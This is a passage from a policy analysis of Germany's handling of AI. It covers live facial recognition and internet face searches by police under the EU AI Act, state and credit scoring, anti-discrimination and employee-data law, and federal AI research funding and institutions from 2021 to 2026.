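Hesse, where the Christian Democrats govern with the SPD, became the first Land to use the Act's exceptions for live recognition. It changed its police law in December 2024, and in July 2025 the police began using live facial recognition on cameras around Frankfurt's main station. With a judge's order, they may search for missing people, victims of crimes such as abduction, and people who pose a terrorist threat.

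*Bundespolizei soll biometrische Gesichtserkennung erhalten* (2026) reported that the CDU/CSU and SPD groups in the Bundestag proposed in July 2026 to let the federal police match live camera images biometrically. The federal police are responsible for railways, airports and borders. The Bundestag voted for the change within days, according to taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026).

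However, the bill needed an absolute majority of all deputies and reached it only at the second attempt, on 25 September, according to ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat also agreed. The deputies voted on the bill as amended by the Interior Committee, according to Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026), so it should include the power they had approved in July.

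Meyer-Seitz's assurance of March 2022 thus lasted about four years at federal level. An EU-wide ban would have prevented both laws.

### Searching the internet for faces

The Merz government also revived the part of the security package that the Bundesrat had blocked. The CDU/CSU and the SPD had planned retrospective matching with internet data in their coalition talks of early 2025, as the civil rights group Humanistische Union noted at the time. The government presented its bills in late April 2026.

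*Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“* (Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a comment on the ministries' drafts, lists who would be able to run such searches. The BKA and the federal police could use them to avert dangers as well as to solve crimes, investigators in criminal cases could look for witnesses as well as suspects, and the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees could check the identity of foreigners without a valid passport.

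The bills may be incompatible with another part of Article 5 of the Act, which bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of images from the internet or surveillance cameras. The bills do not mention such a database, and they require the police to delete the data after each search unless it yields a lead.

Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann argue that police cannot search the internet for a face without a database. Software has to convert each face into a numerical pattern before comparing it with others. Converting the faces on a large part of the internet would take far too long if the work began only when an officer submitted a photograph, so somebody has to collect and process the images beforehand and store the results. An expert opinion commissioned by AlgorithmWatch and an analysis by the Bundestag's research service reached the same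 conclusion. The digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2025) had made the same objection in an open letter.

At a Bundestag hearing on 21 September 2026, the BKA's vice-president, Martina Link, said that the police could use databases kept by providers such as PimEyes and would not have to collect images themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, objected that these providers violate the same ban.

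There is a narrow legal case for Link's position, because an officer who submits one photograph is arguably not using the system that does the scraping. But the search would still depend on a database that nobody may lawfully build with AI in the EU, and Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann argue that the rule of law bars the state from using illegal services. The bills also allow the police to send data to providers outside the EU. An obvious candidate is the American company Clearview AI, which data protection authorities in the Netherlands, France, Greece, Italy and Britain have fined for its face database. A more targeted power, such as comparing a suspect's photograph with pictures on a few named accounts, might survive, but the government has proposed broader powers than that.

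Apart from the police representatives, almost all of the eight experts at the hearing wanted changes, and some wanted the Bundestag to drop the plans. Opponents had collected more than 167,000 signatures by the first reading in July (Baack, 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*). The Bundestag had not taken a final vote on these bills by the time of the hearing, and none has been reported since.

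### Scoring by the state

The coalition came closer to its aim on state scoring. Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfair treatment, meaning treatment that is out of proportion to the behaviour or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. For instance, a job centre could not cut someone's benefits because of a score based on unpaid library fines. The Commission's proposal covered only public authorities, but the final ban also covers companies, which goes beyond what the coalition agreement called for on page 18.

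In another respect the ban is much narrower, since the coalition had wanted to rule out all automated state scoring by AI. A benefits office may still use software that rates claims for fraud risk if the data are relevant and the consequences proportionate, though the Act treats such systems as high-risk. In its 2023 answers, the federal government said the ban was aimed mainly at data taken out of context. It said that evaluating people might remain lawful for purposes such as credit checks, allocating university places and job placement for young people, all of which had come up in the negotiations. The Act does not contain the specific ban Germany had sought on scoring debtors and applicants for social housing. It does forbid using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime.

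### Credit scores

The scoring pledge on page 18 covered only state systems. It left out private credit agencies, whose scores affect most Germans. The largest, SCHUFA, holds data on some 68 million people and sells banks, landlords and phone companies an estimate of how likely a person is to pay. The coalition promised only to examine how to make these scores more transparent.

The EU Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, when it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. The case involved a woman who had been refused a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a rough outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the bank had made the decision. EU data protection law forbids automated decisions of this kind except under certain conditions, such as explicit consent or a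 law with suitable safeguards.

The judgment undercut what the government had told the Left four months earlier. The government had seen no gap in the protection against automated decisions, because a human makes the final decision when software only prepares it. However, a bank clerk has little left to decide if they almost always follow the score.

The cabinet responded in February 2024 with a bill to amend the federal data protection act. It would have barred credit agencies from basing scores on a person's address, name, social media data or bank transactions, and required them to explain on request which criteria had shaped a score and how heavily each had counted. The bill went further than the examination promised on page 170, but the Bundestag never voted on it, and it lapsed at the end of the term. The EU court did more for transparency than the coalition when it ruled in February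 2025, in an Austrian case, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data.

### Employees and discrimination

The promise on page 17 to regulate employee data became more urgent during the term. In March 2023 the European Court of Justice cast doubt on a Hessian rule on employee data that closely resembled the main federal one, leaving employers unsure which parts of German law still applied. The draft law of October 2024 contained rules on profiling, covert monitoring and telling staff when an employer uses AI, but it never reached the Bundestag.

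On page 121 the parties had also promised to evaluate the General Equal Treatment Act, Germany's main anti-discrimination law, close gaps in its protection and widen its scope. The Act covers employment and many everyday contracts but generally not decisions by public authorities, so it does little for someone treated unfairly by a benefits office's software. Job applicants normally have two months after a rejection to claim compensation, and may not find out in that time that software sorted their applications. In 2023 Ferda Ataman, the federal anti-discrimination commissioner, proposed extending the deadline to a year and explicitly covering discrimination by automated systems. The FDP-led Justice Ministry never produced a bill, so the Act did not change.

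### Registers of state systems

AlgorithmWatch proposed a public register and a mandatory impact assessment for the state's own systems, both of which would have made such cases easier to detect. The Left asked the government in 2023 whether authorities would have to inform the public about every AI system they use. The government replied that it was still examining the requirements for federal bodies. It also disclosed four AI projects within P20, the programme to modernise police IT, and said it expected the Act to classify some of them as high-risk. Without a register, the public depends on deputies to ask for such information.

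Neither the coalition nor its successor created a comprehensive public register. The Interior Ministry set up an online catalogue of AI projects in the administration, the "Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten" (marketplace of AI possibilities), but mainly to help authorities reuse each other's work, and no law obliges them to list everything. The AI Act will fill part of the gap when its high-risk rules apply in December 2027 and public bodies must enter the high-risk systems they use in an EU database. The final text also requires police, border and asylum authorities to register, though member states had wanted to exempt them altogether, but their entries go in a section that the public cannot see.

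## Money and institutions for AI research

The promise of more money for AI research should have been one of the easier ones to keep, because the coalition did not need agreement in Brussels and the FDP ran both the Research and the Finance ministry. It is harder to check, because the coalition promised on page 18 to strengthen investment "messbar" (measurably) but gave no figures.

The promise also covers a list of technologies, so a government could claim to have kept it by doubling spending on robotics while freezing spending on AI. For at least one of the listed technologies, quantum systems, the Research Ministry's planned funding fell from 239.9 million euros in 2022 to 215.1 million in 2024, according to figures the federal government gave the CDU/CSU (Bundesregierung, 2025).

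In early 2024 the AfD asked what "measurably" meant. The Bundesregierung replied that both more state spending and a "qualitative" improvement in turning that spending into measurable results could help make Germany and Europe a leading location for AI. On this reading, a flat budget could count as a measurable strengthening if officials spent it better, which is a much weaker promise than most readers would have taken from page 18 of the agreement in 2021.

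Other promises by the SPD, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen and FDP are easier to test. The parties announced "ein zentrales zusätzliches Digitalbudget" (a central additional digital budget; p. 15) and an institute to make data more available and standardised (p. 17). They wrote that they "will found" DATI, an agency for transferring research into practice (p. 20). They also said they wanted a research data law, and promised to improve conditions for the innovation agency SPRIND "umgehend substanziell" (promptly and substantially; p. 21). For research and development, they set a 3.5 per cent target with a deadline (p. 19).

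### The missing baseline

The coalition inherited the previous federal government's national AI strategy of November 2018. That government had planned to spend 3 billion euros on the strategy by 2025 and raised this to 5 billion in December 2020. The extra 2 billion came from the pandemic stimulus package, and this later affected how long the money lasted.

The strategy was hard to evaluate from the start. Bundestag deputies asked the previous government why it had decided against performance indicators. When the cabinet adopted the larger version, Bitkom (2020) complained that the many projects in it lacked clear targets for judging success later.

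There is no reliable figure for how much had been spent by December 2021, when the coalition took office, so nobody can say exactly how much it increased spending over its predecessor. The AI industry's KI Bundesverband (2023) put spending under the strategy at 1.28 billion euros by May 2023. If that is right, the previous government had spent at most about a quarter of the planned 5 billion, and probably a good deal less. But the government told the AfD that it had invested 1.54 billion in AI in 2022 and 2023 alone. At an even pace, it would have spent about 1.1 billion of this by the end of May 2023, leaving less than 200 million for the strategy's first three years. Either the strategy started very slowly or the two counts cover different things.

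### What the government spent

The government said AI made up 0.19 per cent of the federal budget in 2023. Federal spending that year was about 458 billion euros, so AI received roughly 870 million. That leaves about 670 million for 2022 out of the 1.54 billion for the two years, which implies a rise of around 30 per cent in one year. By February 2024 the ministries had committed 836 million for 2024, or 0.18 per cent of the budget.

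Of the 1.54 billion, the government could clearly assign 730 million to research, 209 million to start-ups and smaller companies, 182 million to infrastructure and 28 million to professorships. It could not clearly assign the remaining quarter to any of these categories.

The Research Ministry's own AI funding also rose. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Hochschulbildung* (2024), an answer about AI in higher education, the federal government said that the ministry made available about 280 million euros for AI measures in 2022 and over 405 million in 2023, and that it intended to stay at that level in 2024. This is the best evidence that the coalition kept the promise on page 18, although part of the rise may come from programmes that the previous government had planned.

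The table combines these totals with individual budget lines from the Bundesregierung's *Finanzierung digitaler Projekte* (2024). Amounts are in millions of euros, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (draft budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all ministries | – | about 670 spent (estimate) | about 870 spent (estimate) | 836 committed by February | – |
| AI measures, Research Ministry | – | about 280 made available | over 405 made available | similar level intended | – |
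| AI competence centres | – | – | 58.4 planned, 58.4 spent | 61.2 planned, 9.8 spent by July | 61.0 planned |
| AI service centres | – | – | 33.5 planned, 33.5 spent | 17.8 planned, 2.3 spent by July | 5.5 planned |
| Exascale computer and related projects | – | – | 23.0 planned, 23.0 spent | 65.0 planned, 31.4 spent by July | 13.9 planned |
| Data institute | – | – | 10.0 planned, 0.2 spent | 10.0 planned, 1.2 spent by July | 9.4 planned |

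For 2023, the planned and spent sums are identical on most of the Research Ministry's budget lines. Research projects rarely use exactly what officials expect, so the ministry may have entered the final sums as the plan, which makes the figures weak evidence that it spent on schedule. Other ministries recorded large shortfalls. The Labour Ministry planned 15.5 million euros in 2022 for Civic Coding, a network for AI that serves the common good, and spent 3.5 million. In 2024 it spent 8.6 million of a planned 10 million.

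### The action plan of November 2023

The Research Ministry's AI action plan set total AI funding for the parliamentary term at over 1.6 billion euros. The term had begun two years before the ministry presented the plan in November 2023, and the 2022 money and most of the 2023 money, together about 685 million euros, had already gone to projects. If 2024 funding stayed at the 2023 level, the ministry would have needed about 500 million euros in 2025 to reach the total, unless it had counted spending outside the yearly figures. When the government repeated the total to parliament in August 2024, it did not say how much was new money. It did list committed and uncommitted money for 2025 by programme. For example, only 3.6 million of the 61.0 million euros planned for the competence centres was still uncommitted.

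*Pressemitteilung zur Veröffentlichung des Aktionsplans KI des Bundesministeriums für Bildung und Forschung* (2023), from the AI industry association KI Bundesverband, called the plan an important commitment and a clear survey of opportunities and problems. But the association saw no joint government response to the rapid progress in AI, which was the plan's main limitation, and called an update of the old strategy urgent. The ministry itself described the plan as an update of its own contribution to the AI strategy and wrote that the other ministries needed to contribute too. In August, the association had complained that Germany had enough good strategy papers but too little implementation.

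The permanent funding of the AI competence centres is a more solid achievement than the plan. Five of the six research centres are at universities, and since July 2022 the federal government and the Länder have funded these five institutionally, so they no longer depend on grants that expire after a few years. By mid-2024 the Research Ministry had committed more than 50 million euros a year to the competence centres up to 2028. Secure funding lets a centre offer permanent jobs and take on research that lasts longer than a single grant.

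### Computing capacity

Public computing for researchers expanded. The government spent 69 million euros on high-performance computing in 2023 and 90 million in 2024, and it shared the cost of Jupiter, a supercomputer in Jülich, with the EU and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Jupiter is Europe's first exascale computer, which means it can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. It was part of the coalition's programme but opened in September 2025, under Merz.

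Companies benefited less than researchers. The government told the AfD that researchers already had computers capable of training large language models, and cited OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded project that was doing so. It conceded that companies, especially smaller ones and start-ups, had too little computing capacity. KI Bundesverband had proposed a dedicated German computing infrastructure for large AI models in January 2023. The government examined the idea, called it unsuitable and also said it had no money for it.

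The government's own answer was to improve companies' access through four AI service centres, which it had funded since 2022 to offer computing power and advice. Its goals for them became vaguer. In August 2022 it aimed to spread the practical use of AI by 2025, for example through the centres. In April 2023 it changed the goal so that the centres only had to make "an important contribution" to this, which they could do even if few more companies used AI. Their planned funding then fell from 17.8 million euros in 2024 to 5.5 million in the draft budget for 2025, just as they were due to move from construction to regular operation.

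### The court ruling and the end of the stimulus money

On 15 November 2023, about a week after the ministry presented the action plan, the Federal Constitutional Court voided the government's transfer of 60 billion euros in unused pandemic borrowing rights to a fund for climate and economic projects. The coalition then had to rework its 2024 budget.

The effect on AI is difficult to isolate. The ruling made it harder to find money for anything new, but the AI spending committed for 2024 was close to the estimated level for 2023. The sharper cuts came in the draft budget for 2025, and the budget notes suggest that at least some of them had another cause: the previous government's temporary pandemic stimulus money, which had paid for the increase from 3 to 5 billion euros, was running out. The coalition had not secured a replacement for much of it. The Research Ministry also planned no new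 grants in 2025 under several AI programmes, including those for smaller companies and for training specialists, so most of the money there would go to projects already under way.

### The digital budget that never came

The federal government's *Digitalstrategie* (2022) said that the Finance, Digital and Economy ministries and the Chancellery were planning the promised digital budget. They were also to find out whether the strategy needed more money than the ministries already had. A central budget could have paid for projects that no single ministry wanted to fund, and such projects were a common problem in German digital policy.

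By August 2023 the KI Bundesverband considered the digital budget more than doubtful, and it was never created. In January 2025 the government listed the "missing digital budget", along with the end of the coalition, as a reason why a planned chatbot for families was at risk. In reply to a question from the AfD, the Merz government said it would not introduce such a budget (Bundesregierung 2026). It had also stopped pursuing the 2022 strategy and did not plan to evaluate it, so there will be no official final assessment of the projects.

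### Four institutions

The coalition kept its promise to SPRIND, but took two years to do so. The agency, founded in Leipzig in 2019, funds risky inventions that might create new markets, in AI and many other fields. A law that took effect at the end of 2023 reduced the ministries' control over the agency's decisions and let it carry part of its unspent money into the following year. These changes removed obstacles the agency had complained about since it was founded.

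The coalition had promised in firm wording to found DATI, but it broke up without doing so. The Research Ministry did start a pilot programme, DATIpilot, which funded some AI research. In 2024 the pilot supported 30 joint projects involving universities, and together with an older programme for regional innovation it put 24.9 million euros into cooperation on AI research. Some of the universities that the agency was meant to help therefore received money.

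The Economy Ministry planned 10 million euros for the data institute in 2023 but spent only 207,000. By July 2024 the ministry had spent another 1.2 million and signed contracts worth about 6 million for 2025. The delay meant that researchers and start-ups got little from the institute during the coalition's term.

The research data law was supposed to give researchers easier access to data, which AI projects need in large quantities. In December 2024, after the coalition had collapsed, the government still listed the law as "begun" and its completion by the end of 2025 as "likely". It had paid a law firm 128,000 euros for work on the law that year. No bill reached the Bundestag before the election.

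### The 3.5 per cent target

Germany spent about 3.1 per cent of its gross domestic product on research and development in both 2021 and 2023. The shortfall from the target was roughly 17 billion euros a year, about twenty times what all the federal ministries together spent on AI, so even a very large AI programme would have done little to close it.

The coalition could not have closed that gap alone, since companies carry out about two thirds of German research and development. Governments can encourage companies to spend more through tax relief and grants but cannot order them to. High inflation also raised GDP in euros, so research spending had to grow quickly just to keep its share. The previous government had set the same target for the same year, and the Merz government has moved the date to 2030.

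### More research or more programmes?

New professorships are the clearest sign that Germany gained research capacity. The 2018 strategy called for 100 additional AI professorships, and Germany reached that target in May 2022, five months after the coalition took office. By August 2024 there were 150. The previous government deserves most of the credit for the first 100, but the coalition deserves some credit for the rest.

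The coalition promised to support links between strong research centres, and in 2022 the Research Ministry invited applications for joint German-French AI projects. ELLIS, one of the European networks that the government cited, predates the coalition. It began in 2018 on the initiative of the Max Planck Society and had 41 units in 16 countries by 2024.

Some leading researchers thought all this was far too small. In September 2023, holders of Humboldt professorships, which the government uses to attract top scientists from abroad, met in Aachen and called for more investment in AI. One of them later told the newspaper *Die Welt* that funding had to increase tenfold. They stood to gain from larger research budgets, but they also knew what laboratories elsewhere could afford. The government replied that their declaration largely matched what it was already doing, which avoided the question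 of scale. It also admitted that it had no overview of private investment in AI in Germany, so it could not say whether public money was attracting private money or replacing it.

In February 2024 the government defended its record by pointing to publications, saying that Germany was among the top five countries in AI research and that Europe was level with the United States and China. But the Bundesregierung's *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie* (2019) had already ranked Germany fifth, and at that time Europe was publishing more AI papers than either the United States or China. The two statements may rest on different counts, and staying fifth in a fast-growing field does require more papers each year. Still, the government's own indicator does not show that Germany gained ground on its competitors.
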